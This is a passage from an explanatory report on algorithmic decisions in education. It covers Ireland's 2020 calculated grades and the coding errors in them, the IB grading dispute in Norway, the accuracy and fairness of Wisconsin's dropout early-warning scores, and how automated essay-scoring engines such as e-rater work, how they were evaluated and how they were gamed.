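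The department then hired ETS to review the code, and by 3 October ETS had found a third error. If a student had not taken all three core subjects, the program should have filled the gap with a national average, but it used the student's next best subject.

The department corrected the code and ran the data through the model again. It raised 6,870 results by one grade each, for 6,100 students, about one in ten of those taking the Leaving Certificate. The errors had also made some grades too high, and the department let students keep these. It sent the corrected results to the Central Applications Office, which handles college applications, so that students who had missed an offer could get a place that year or a deferred one.

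Only about 1.7% of grades went up, but they were spread across 614 of the 741 schools and exam centres, according to the Department of Education's *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD*. A coding error can affect every school in the country, whereas an examiner who misreads a mark scheme affects only the scripts they mark. Students could not have found the errors by comparing their two marks or checking that their own data had been entered properly, because the mistakes were in how the program handled data about whole classes.

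### Freddie Sherry's case

Freddie Sherry was a student at Belvedere College, a fee-paying school in Dublin with a strong record in the Leaving Certificate. His teachers' estimates would have given him 542 points towards college entry, but the calculated grades gave him 487. He argued that his results were unfairly low because the model ignored his school's past success, and that the minister had unlawfully interfered in a process that an independent committee oversaw. He also claimed a legitimate expectation that the State would use school history, because it had committed itself to doing so. According to The Irish Times' *Model would have seen some Leaving Cert grades fall 70%, court hears*, his lawyers told the court that draft models showed schools with poor past results would benefit from leaving the history out.

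The State denied that the decision was unlawful and said there was no reason to think the student would have received higher grades if schools' past results had stayed in the model. It also argued that the minister had acted in the public interest because the grades needed public acceptance.

The High Court ruled against Sherry in March 2021. Mr Justice Charles Meenan held that the choice of model was government policy, which the court had no power to review. He also found that Sherry had not shown any unfairness that would make the system unlawful. Belvedere's estimates were well above its results in previous years, so it was "not at all surprising" that the model had lowered Sherry's marks. The school had kept its position relative to others. The judge added that even if the history had stayed in the final model, it would have had so little weight that Sherry's grades would hardly have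 changed. More than 60 other cases had been waiting for the ruling.

Expert evidence in the case indicated that school history was a significant source of information. According to RTÉ's *High Court dismisses Leaving Cert calculated grades challenge* (2021), the judge said that the State had to sacrifice some statistical accuracy to gain public acceptance. He compared school history with gender and socio-economic background, which might also improve predictions but which the public might not accept as reasons for giving someone a different grade.

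Foley objected that a student's exam result depends on "their effort on the exam paper and nobody else's". This is a good reason to leave out school history, but it also applies to much of what stayed in the model, including classmates' Junior Cycle results, which could affect a student's grade.

### The International Baccalaureate and Norway

For its May 2020 session, the IB calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predicted grades and data about their schools. Because coursework is the student's own work, these grades were closer to a score than the English ones were. The dispute was mainly about the school data, a part of the model the IB called "school context". It included historical data, so earlier students' results could affect a current student's grade.

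Students called the grades unfair and inaccurate. In Norway, many graduates and parents wrote to the government, and the Ministry of Education and Research's *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model* (2020) asked the IB to explain how its grading differed from a normal year. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB declined to publish the model and insisted that it was not an algorithm. Experts rejected this because a fixed procedure for turning data into grades is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The IB also pointed out that average scores were similar to those of earlier years, but the students were disputing their individual grades.

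Norway's data protection authority took up the complaints. It could do so because grades are personal data, which European law requires organisations to process fairly and keep accurate. The authority asked the IB for details of how it handled students' results, then gave advance notice that it intended to order the IB to correct them. Privacy Kit, a data protection newsletter, quotes the authority's view that the IB had processed personal data "in an unfair manner" and that the year's grades were "inaccurate".

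The authority objected to grades based on school context and historical data, which describe other people. On this view, a grade could be inaccurate even if the model worked as its designers intended. But the authority had no exam results to show that any particular grade was wrong, and it is hard to say what the correct grade would have been. The IB could have removed the school data and recalculated the grades, but the new grades would still have been partly predictions, and they might have been further from what students would have got in the exams.

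The notice was a draft decision, and the IB had until 21 August to contest it. *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the IB then adjusted the results and promised that no student would get a lower grade than before. Scotland and Ireland made the same promise when they changed their grades. The promise protected students who had already made plans based on their results, but it left in place any grades that were too high, and other applicants had to compete with students who held them.

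| | Scotland | Ireland | International Baccalaureate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Teachers' estimates and rankings, the school's past results, national results | Teachers' marks and rankings, group Junior Cycle results, limited national data | Coursework, teachers' predicted grades, school data |
| Disclosure of the method | Full method on results day | Main changes six days before results, technical reports on results day | The IB declined to publish the model |
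| Grounds for challenge | At first, evidence of the student's work. After the reversal, discrimination or administrative error | Errors in handling data, with an exam in November as an alternative | In Norway, complaints about unfair or inaccurate use of personal data |
| Outcome | Schools' estimates replaced the lowered grades after a week | Calculated grades stood, with 6,870 raised after coding errors. The court challenge failed | The IB adjusted grades without lowering any, after Norway's draft order |

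## Wisconsin's dropout predictions and the fairness of judging by group statistics

For about ten years, Wisconsin predicted which students would finish high school on time. Unlike the exam authorities of 2020, it then found out how often its predictions were right. The predictions drew on other people's records, as the calculated grades had, so they raised the same moral objection.

### How the state scored its students

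Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. It gave students aged about 11 to 15 a score from 0 to 100, meant to be their likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs: attendance, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools, state test results, the student's school and a combination of demographic attributes. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income.

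Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The data was old because the department had to wait for those outcomes. For example, it trained the model for students in eighth grade (aged 13 or 14) in 2020–21 on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The department assigned risk labels by comparing scores with a threshold of 78.5, allowing a margin of error of about three points for most students. With that margin, a score of 75 meant high risk, 80 moderate and 82 low. About 11% of students were labelled high risk each year and 6% moderate. Counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new high-school students to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the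 department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help students then received.

Students could hardly challenge a score they had never heard of. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a school near Milwaukee, say they learned about DEWS only when a reporter contacted them. Schools had been receiving lists twice a year that showed a green, yellow or red mark beside each name.

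### How often the scores were right

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. When a random student who graduated on time is compared with a random student who didn't, the scores rank the on-time graduate as lower risk about 80% of the time.

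The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, described the predictions as wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can only apply to the high-risk labels, since most students were labeled low-risk and nearly all of those students graduated. It is also roughly what the threshold implies, because a student with a score of 75 has, by the department's definition, a 75% chance of graduating on time. A high-risk label is wrong about a student who graduates on time only if it means "will not graduate", though a teacher who sees a red mark beside a name may well read it that way.

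The scores were also too pessimistic. The department said a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time, but Perdomo and colleagues found that students consistently graduated at higher rates than their scores implied. The gap was wider for White students. About 80% of White students with scores of about 35 graduated on time, the same rate as non-White students with scores of about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally at risk.

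This can be consistent with The Markup's finding that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White ones, if The Markup's error rate is the share of eventual graduates who were labeled high-risk. Suppose every student has either a 95% or a 70% chance of graduating, and the system labels exactly those with a 70% chance as high-risk. A group with 90 students at 95% and 10 at 70% should produce 92.5 graduates, 7 of them labeled high-risk, or 8%. A group with 50 students at each level should produce 82.5 graduates, 35 of them labeled high-risk, or 42%. The rates differ even though students with the same chance of graduating get the same label in both groups. In 2019–20, over 94% of Wisconsin's White students and 75% of its Black students graduated on time, so even perfectly calibrated scores would probably have produced a higher rate of false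 alarms for Black students.

### Whether a label helped

A high-risk label was supposed to lead to help that would keep the student from dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether it did with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are nearly identical, but only those below the cutoff got the high-risk label. If the label led to useful help, students just below the cutoff should have graduated more often than those just above it.

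They did, by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, which is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to be included in the estimate, and its 95% confidence interval, from −2 to 11.6 points, includes zero. The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points, and its interval also includes zero.

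The data are as compatible with a large benefit from the label as with none, though The Markup (2023) took the result as a sign that the label may not have helped at all. If it didn't help, treating students differently by race would be hard to justify. The data also don't show how the system affected students far below the line, or whether it affected whole schools, for example by making staff pay more attention to absences.

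Experiments elsewhere give early-warning systems modest support. *Difficult Lessons* describes a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to use such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also cites the trial as evidence of fewer course failures. A year was too short to measure any effect on graduation.

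### Schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students who were not in the training data. Of the 11% of students the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time. For the school-and-district model, the figure was 68%.

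The model using individual data found about 300 more students who would not graduate on time, out of some 4,400 selected. Perdomo and colleagues think this difference hardly matters. If help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student who wasn't already almost certain to graduate, then helping 4,400 such students produces 220 extra graduates whichever model picks them.

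The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. If it works best for students who are furthest behind, individual data are useful. Perdomo and colleagues suspect the opposite, because the students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores and so had less ground to make up. Wisconsin can't settle the question from its own experience because it kept no systematic record of the help. Choosing by school would also miss struggling students in good schools. But it could direct money to smaller classes or better buildings, which individual scores can't do. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

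### What Wisconsin has done since

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew its dropout prediction scores on 12 October 2023. Its letter to school districts called this a pause to explore tools that met current needs, and did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department's website still carried a notice that it was evaluating the system's future. The department told districts to rely on local data. Schools still have other state dashboards, including one the department updated for 2025–26 to preview "target groups".

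Wisconsin's graduation rate has not fallen. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. This does not show that the scores were useless, because those students started high school in 2021, while the system was still running. Students who started in autumn 2023 are due to graduate in 2027.

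### One student, many probabilities

The department described a score as the graduation rate of "similar students", but there are many ways to be similar. Ana is an invented student at a school with a poor record. She is rarely absent, and she changed schools last year. The state has records of 1,000 earlier students:

| Group Ana belongs to | Students | Graduated on time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
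| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Her school | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Rarely absent | 800 | 767 | 96% |
| Her school, rarely absent | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Her school, rarely absent, changed schools last year | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Under Wisconsin's rules, Ana is at high risk when grouped with students at her school and at low risk when grouped with students who are rarely absent. Grouping her by both facts puts her at low risk, and adding her move puts her back at high risk. All the percentages are correct. The last group is the most like Ana, but it has only ten members, and one more graduate among them would have changed her label to moderate.

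Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics, and the two usually differ. Adding more facts about a person doesn't necessarily lead to one true figure, because the matching group shrinks until only that person is left. The problem has practical consequences in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks.

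Dawid finds a way to narrow the disagreement. If two forecasters have the same information about everyone, and each one's average forecast matches the actual rate in every subgroup that the information can identify, their forecasts for each person must agree in the long run. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, though statistics alone can't solve it for one individual.

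Such a forecast is still correct only relative to the information it uses. Somebody has to decide whether to include race or the school's history, and accuracy is not the only consideration. Ireland left school history out of its 2020 model even though experts considered it informative.

### Treating people as individuals

Newton objected to the state predicting anything about students, and both he and Townsend were shocked that race was an input. People often express this objection by saying that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual, and that judging someone by a group's record violates that right. England's example student in 35th place, who got a U largely because earlier students at the school had failed, could make the same objection.

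Taken literally, though, the right would rule out nearly every judgement. A teacher who trusts a mock exam is relying on how earlier students with similar marks did later. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that treating people as individuals can't mean avoiding generalisations. He considers a weaker reading, that it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. By that standard, a model with 40 inputs does better than a counsellor who remembers two facts about a student, and England's formula does badly because it set aside most of what teachers knew. But the standard allows race as an input if it improves the prediction, so it doesn't address what upset the two students.

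Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher, grounds the right to be treated as an individual in autonomy. On this view, decision-makers must give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives through their choices. A student's essay and regular attendance are evidence of this kind, but skin colour and last year's failure rate at the student's school are not. Decision-makers may still generalise, as long as they give enough weight to the person's own work and choices.

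This explains much of the anger about the 2020 grades, but it is hard to apply. England's teachers ranked students partly on their work, so a student could move up by outperforming a classmate, but not if the whole class improved together. In Wisconsin, attendance and suspensions only partly reflect students' choices. Townsend changed schools often, once because her parents removed her from a school that had failed to deal with racist bullying. The department's mobility rating rose with the number of moves in a year, whatever the reason. It is also unclear from Eidelson's view how much weight is enough.

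Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, suggest another test, which is easier to use in public. They argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as reasons that people would broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. "You missed 25 days of school" could pass this test. It is hard to imagine a counsellor telling a student that they got a red mark partly because they are Black.

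### Is an unbiased error fair?

Ofqual chose the version of its model whose errors were less closely related to the make-up of the school. This reflects the idea that grading errors are fair if they don't fall more heavily on one group than another. The idea has some merit, since losing a grade by chance is fairer than losing it for being poor.

Whether a model's errors average out depends on which groups someone checks. Suppose a model grades ten strong students at schools with modest records one grade too low, and ten weak students at schools with excellent records one grade too high. The average error is zero overall, and also zero for girls and for boys if each set of ten has five of each. But anyone who knew a student's earlier results and school could have predicted the direction of the error. Dawid makes the same point with a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day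 in a place where it rains every other day. The forecasts are right on average but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

England's formula was prone to errors of this kind. For example, an exceptional student at a school with a modest record was more likely than other students to get the wrong grade.

Random errors would be easier to defend, but chance is still a poor way to assign grades when better evidence exists. In 2020, a student's coursework and mock exams might have shown that a grade was wrong, but the formula didn't take them into account. Checking for bias is worthwhile, but the absence of bias doesn't make up for an error that somebody could have corrected.

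### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including Navigate, a tool that colleges use to predict dropout. They identify seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix, and conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids them.

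Most of the flaws fit Wisconsin:

- A good prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision, and the department left the decision to schools.
- The system predicted on-time graduation, which is a different thing from needing help. A student who takes five years to graduate counts as a failure.
- The training data came from students several years older, and the 2020–21 scores had to reuse old test results because the pandemic had cancelled the tests.
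- Accuracy has limits when the outcome lies years ahead.
- Errors differed by race.
- Students had no practical way to contest a score.

The remaining flaw, that people change their behaviour to suit the measure, probably mattered least, since hardly any students knew the system existed.

Schools still have to decide whom to help if they don't have a model. Without scores, counsellors will make predictions from less information and with prejudices that nobody has measured. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* adds that a model can pick up patterns school leaders miss, and can pool data for districts too small to learn from their own. The flaws also vary in severity. DEWS sorted students reasonably well, so the limits of prediction were not its main weakness. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami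 (2022) propose evaluating each tool and its data against a set of questions, which some tools could pass.

The reply is right that a model should be compared with what would replace it. In Wisconsin, the replacement could be a simple ranking of schools, which performs nearly as well as the full model, rather than a counsellor's hunch. The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues want to place on developers would not have been heavy. In the ten years it had, the department could have met much of it by recording what help students received and whether it worked.

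### Offering help and closing off options

The harm a wrong prediction does depends on how a school uses it. About 70% of the students labelled high-risk were going to graduate on time. If the label leads to a conversation with a counsellor, a false alarm takes up half an hour and might embarrass the student. If a school used the label to decide who could take advanced courses, most of the students it turned away would have been on course to graduate. Calculated grades were used in this harsher way, since universities gave out places based on them.

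Help can also do harm. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatising the "dropout". Newton thought that the words "high risk" would discourage the students they described. A school can reduce this danger by showing the label only to the people who arrange the help. But help is scarce, and every student who moves up the list pushes another down, so ranking errors matter even when everyone means well.

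When a prediction closes off an option, it also prevents anyone from finding out whether it was wrong. Townsend's counsellor would not recommend her for advanced courses because she had struggled in earlier ones. The counsellor relied on Townsend's own record, without an algorithm or any mention of race, but was still predicting from how students with similar records usually do. Townsend applied anyway, with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and was soon enjoying classes in literature and psychology. If the counsellor had been able to keep her out, nobody would have learned how she would do.

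## Essay-scoring engines before large language models

Wisconsin's dropout scores came from records about students, whereas essay-scoring software marks the student's own work. But the programs that came before large language models used properties such as word length and error rates to predict the mark a human would give, without following the essay's meaning.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he called the intrinsic qualities that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, "trins". A computer couldn't measure these, so Page looked for "proxes", measurable quantities that correlate with them. For example, the proportion of uncommon words could stand in for word choice.

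For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes, including the numbers of commas, spelling errors and prepositions. Page then used multiple regression to find the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgements. Essay length had the largest weight, followed by variation in word length. The computer's marks correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgements.

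In a harder test, Page fitted the weights to 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others by different students. He published the correlations between each pair of five judges, four teachers and the computer, and invited readers to guess which was the computer. It was hard to tell, because all ten correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61. The program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was modest. With a correlation of 0.5, one teacher's marks account for only a quarter of the variation in another's.

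Critics had expected the computer to fail at judging creativity. Page therefore had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, and each essay received eight ratings per trait. Corrected for the teachers' inconsistency, the correlation between the computer's scores and their ratings was 0.78 for creativity, 0.77 for style and 0.69 for mechanics. Page blamed human inconsistency for the difficulty of marking creativity.

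That doesn't really answer the critics. None of the 30 proxes measured originality, and Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. The most likely explanation is that students whom teachers considered creative also tended to use longer and more varied words. A program can use that pattern to rank most students accurately and still fail to recognize an original writer with a plain vocabulary.

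Page was still working on proxes, the measurable features that stand in for the intrinsic qualities of writing he called trins, three decades later. Education Week (1995) describes a newer version of his program that his team tuned on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing exam. He accepted that the goal was to measure the trins and thought the program was "getting closer".

### How e-rater produces a mark

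The testing organisation ETS has used an engine called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe a version with only ten features, far fewer than its rivals. One competitor used hundreds and didn't disclose them. The engine works in four steps:

1. **Extract the features.** The program counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style, and divides each count by the number of words. It finds some grammar errors by looking for pairs of neighbouring words that are unusually rare in edited text. It also labels passages as thesis, main point, support or conclusion, and compares the result with a standard five-paragraph essay. The other features are the average length of these passages, the rarity and length of the words, and two measures of how closely the vocabulary matches that of earlier essays on the same question.
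2. **Fit the weights.** Each feature is put on a common scale, as a number of standard deviations above or below average. Regression on essays that people have already marked then gives the weights, although experts can set or limit them. Organisation and the length of passages generally had the highest weights. The two measures of vocabulary for the question had about 15% between them.
3. **Predict the mark.** The program takes the weighted average of the features and rescales it so that its marks have the same average and spread as a human marker's. Regression alone would bunch the marks in the middle.
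4. **Flag odd essays.** Separate checks pick out essays that the engine shouldn't mark.

ETS tested such checks on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The test then had two essays, one arguing a position on an issue and the other assessing someone else's argument. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research summaries, reports that flags for repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and excessive problems caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that people had scored zero.

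A feature-based engine has some advantages over a language model. Williamson notes that experts can fully explain how it reached a mark, and that it always gives the same essay the same mark. But that explanation may be little comfort to a student, because a clear calculation can still reward the wrong thing.

Suppose an invented engine has three features and marks essays by this formula:

mark = 3.5 + 1.5 × (0.3a + 0.5d + 0.2w)

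Here, a is accuracy, d is development and w is word length, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The average essay has 4 errors per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 words per main point, with a standard deviation of 20. A student writes 300 words with 12 errors and five main points, then adds 20 words of error-free filler to each point.

| Feature | Weight | Original essay | Padded essay | Change in standard deviations |
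|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Words per main point | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | +1.0 |
| Average letters per word | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The original essay is average on every feature, so its mark is 3.5. The padding adds 1.5 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or almost a full mark, for a new total of about 4.5. It raises the mark by making the points longer and spreading the same 12 errors over more words, even though it adds no new ideas.

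Length is a useful clue to an essay's quality when students write in good faith, since those with more to say usually write more. It becomes less useful once students know that the engine gives longer essays higher scores.

### The 2012 competition

In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition to test how well software could mark school essays. In one part, nine established developers, including ETS and Pearson, ran their engines on answers from state tests that people had already marked. Mark Shermis, a dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner reported that the engines' marks were similar to human ones. A university press release described the levels of accuracy as virtually identical.

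Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, disputed this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024). He points out that only 4,343 of the collection's 22,029 answers were in the test sets. In five of the eight sets, answers averaged fewer than 175 words, and examiners marked four of those five for understanding of a text, not the quality of the writing. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building. Perelman was fairly confident that he could write a program to mark the answers to it by counting key words, although he had last taken a programming class in 1967.

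His most serious objection was that the study compared the human markers with each other, but compared the engines with an official mark based on the human ones. In four sets, the official mark was the higher of the two human marks whenever they differed. An engine could learn to lean towards the higher mark, while the human markers were marking as usual. In one of these sets, the two human markers agreed exactly on 59% of answers, and the median engine matched the official mark on 68%.

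In another set, the mismatch favoured the people. Two people each gave a mark from 1 to 6, and the official mark was the sum of their marks. The engines had to match one of 11 possible totals, while the people only had to agree on one of six marks, so the people's 64% exact agreement and the best engine's 47% aren't comparable either.

Only one set, made up of responses to a single essay question, allowed a fair comparison. Its official mark was the first human scorer's mark, so the second scorer and the engines had the same target. For ideas and style, the second scorer matched that mark exactly on 76% of essays, and the best engine did so on 70%. For grammar and other conventions, the figures were 73% and 69%.

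The study also reported no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance. According to Perelman, Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had made omitting them a condition of taking part. A study without such tests is a poor basis for claiming that machines can replace human markers.

### Agreement without understanding

Perelman has also argued that length explains much of the agreement between engines and people. E-rater's developers, Attali and Burstein, had already acknowledged that a program that considers only length can agree with a human marker almost as well as another human does. They said that such a program was clearly not valid, and that agreement on single essays was therefore not enough to validate an engine.

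Researchers tested e-rater's consistency by comparing the marks that almost 2,000 students got for two essays on different topics. The correlation between the two e-rater marks was 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human markers, so the engine was as consistent as a pair of people. But a crude measure such as essay length can also be consistent. In Page's study, the lengths of two essays that the same student wrote about a month apart had a correlation of 0.55.

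Better evidence comes from comparing test marks with grades for writing that students did elsewhere. ETS researchers collected coursework from about 1,700 prospective graduate students and had trained markers grade it. Wendler and Bridgeman report that these grades had a correlation of 0.31 with one person's marks for the students' test essays and 0.24 with e-rater's. The correlation was 0.38 for two people's marks combined and 0.33 for one person's combined with e-rater's. E-rater's marks did reflect how well students wrote outside the test, but less than a human marker's did, and combining them with one person's marks raised the correlation only slightly.

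### Fooling the engine

In a test that ETS published in 2001, researchers invited experts to write essays that would trick e-rater. The participants included writing specialists, linguists, and experts in testing and software, according to NCTE, the American association of English teachers. They succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get a higher mark than human markers would give, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to get a lower one. Repeating a paragraph was particularly effective, either unchanged or with a slightly different first sentence. ETS later added flags to send such essays to people.

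The test showed that experts could cheat the engine, but it didn't measure how often students did. In 2014 Perelman and a group of students made cheating look much easier with the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few key words into grammatical nonsense. Commercial engines gave some of its essays high marks.

ETS had already answered this kind of demonstration. In a 2005 article that Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, ETS accepted that clever nonsense could fool the software, but said critics were assuming that no person would read the essay. This is a good defence of a test in which somebody reads every essay, but it doesn't apply to a test that uses the engine alone.

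Coaching is a more realistic threat to these engines than nonsense essays. *A few more e-rater notes*, from TOEFL Resources, explains how teachers prepare students for TOEFL, an English test that ETS runs. A student memorises an opening about health or careers that fits almost any question, followed by a bland general sentence in perfect English. Doing this in two paragraphs supplies 15% or 20% of the essay. The memorised text is much like the padding in the invented example, and it is harder to detect than repeated paragraphs.

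Language models let anyone produce fluent padding. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater gave AI-generated GRE essays higher marks than trained people did. The essays were strong on grammar and organisation, even when their arguments were limited. Hao, a research director at ETS, says this doesn't mean e-rater is flawed, because its builders trained it on human writing, in which good language usually goes with good thinking. But coached students were writing fluent essays with weak reasoning long before AI. Hao expects this overscoring to be greatest where nobody supervises the writing, and wants future engines to put more weight on evidence and reasoning.

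### Differences between groups

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) examined the marks that e-rater and human raters gave GRE essays, by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups, the averages were almost identical. The main exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters on a six-point scale. There was no such gap in Taiwan, so language alone couldn't explain it. On argument essays, African American test takers averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

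Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that Chinese coaching schools were teaching students to memorise long passages of general text. A person would mark an essay down for drifting off the topic, but e-rater couldn't reliably detect this. The gap between human and e-rater scores was smaller for argument essays, where memorised text is harder to fit in, which supports this explanation.

A later ETS study looked at 4,005 issue essays from mainland China. These essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but scored higher for organisation and vocabulary. Experts re-marked some of the essays on which human markers and e-rater disagreed most, including essays by Taiwanese and African American test takers. Wendler and Bridgeman report the study's conclusion that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much weight to length and sometimes gave too little to content.

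The way the engine combines its features may also matter. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human markers seemed to follow conditional rules. One such rule might cap an essay that doesn't answer the question at 2, however well written it is. When an engine instead uses a weighted sum of features, good vocabulary can make up for a missing argument.

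These gaps would barely show up in the overall figures. In one ETS evaluation, the average difference between e-rater and human raters was only 0.01 of a standard deviation across all issue essays, but as much as 0.60 for essays from China. The difference for essays from China would matter to an applicant competing with coached students for a university place.

### A machine that checks a person

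ETS could have averaged the human and machine marks. In an early test, researchers took 5,950 people who had sat the GRE twice and used marks from one sitting to predict the final writing score from the other:

| Marking of each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| Average of one person and e-rater | 77.7% |

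Averaging the human and e-rater marks worked best, but ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check on the human mark. E-rater gave essays by Chinese test-takers higher marks than human raters did, and averaging would have carried half of that difference into the final marks. Some users of the scores might also not have accepted a mark that came partly from a machine.

Under the GRE design, a person marks the essay. E-rater also marks it as a check, but its mark doesn't count toward the score. If the two marks are within half a point, the person's mark stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and ETS averages the two human marks. If the human marks differ by more than a point, a third person also marks the essay.

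ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human reader. It reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, each writing two essays. At the expected rates, the check would have saved over 700,000 second readings that year, despite the frequent disagreement.

Ramineni and Williamson say the check prevented the group differences from harming anyone's reported score. It does protect people from the machine's mark, but the machine still affects which human mistakes get caught. Suppose an essay full of memorised text deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4. If the first person correctly gives it a 3, the scores differ and a second person scores the essay. If the first person mistakenly gives it a 4, the scores match and the mistake stands. The reverse can happen to a good essay that e-rater scores too low. ETS found no worrying differences between groups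 under this design, so the effect on averages was probably small, but that doesn't rule out mistakes about individuals.

TOEFL used e-rater less cautiously. It averaged the human and machine marks, and called in another person only if the two differed by at least 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5, according to ETS research quoted by TOEFL Resources. The tutor objects that a memorised passage could raise a student's mark considerably without reaching that limit. The objection seems fair, because an essay given a 3 by a person and a 4 by the machine would get 3.5 without a second person reading it.

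### Tests without a human marker

Some tests went further and had software alone score the writing. Aull's examples are ACCUPLACER and WritePlacer, which American colleges use to place students in courses. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large test with fully automated scoring, PTE Academic, which is Pearson's English test for people who want to study or work abroad. Test takers valued the consistency of the scoring but doubted whether it could capture the finer points of their performance.

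The engine's marks don't vary by examiner, and this consistency matters to someone whose university place or visa depends on the result. But any weakness in the engine affects every test taker in the same way, and there is no human mark to compare with the engine's. The developer has to rely on the engine's flags or on separate checks by people to find the problem.

Scoring errors also matter more in some tests than in others. A college can move a misplaced student to another writing course after a week or two, but an applicant whose English test is scored too low may lose the chance of admission. The case for using an engine alone is therefore stronger for course placement than for admissions.

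Australia's testing authority planned to introduce machine marking for the writing test in NAPLAN, the national assessment of literacy and numeracy, but education ministers chose to keep human markers for the 2018 tests after teachers' unions and others objected. Williamson confirms that in England, using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark would break Ofqual's regulations, though Ofqual supports research into using it to check human marking.

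## Texas and Massachusetts: state tests scored by machine

In Texas, Massachusetts and New Jersey, software alone marks most of the essays children write in state tests, a practice that England's rules forbid. People read only a sample, plus essays that the software is likely to mark incorrectly.

### How Texas scores an essay

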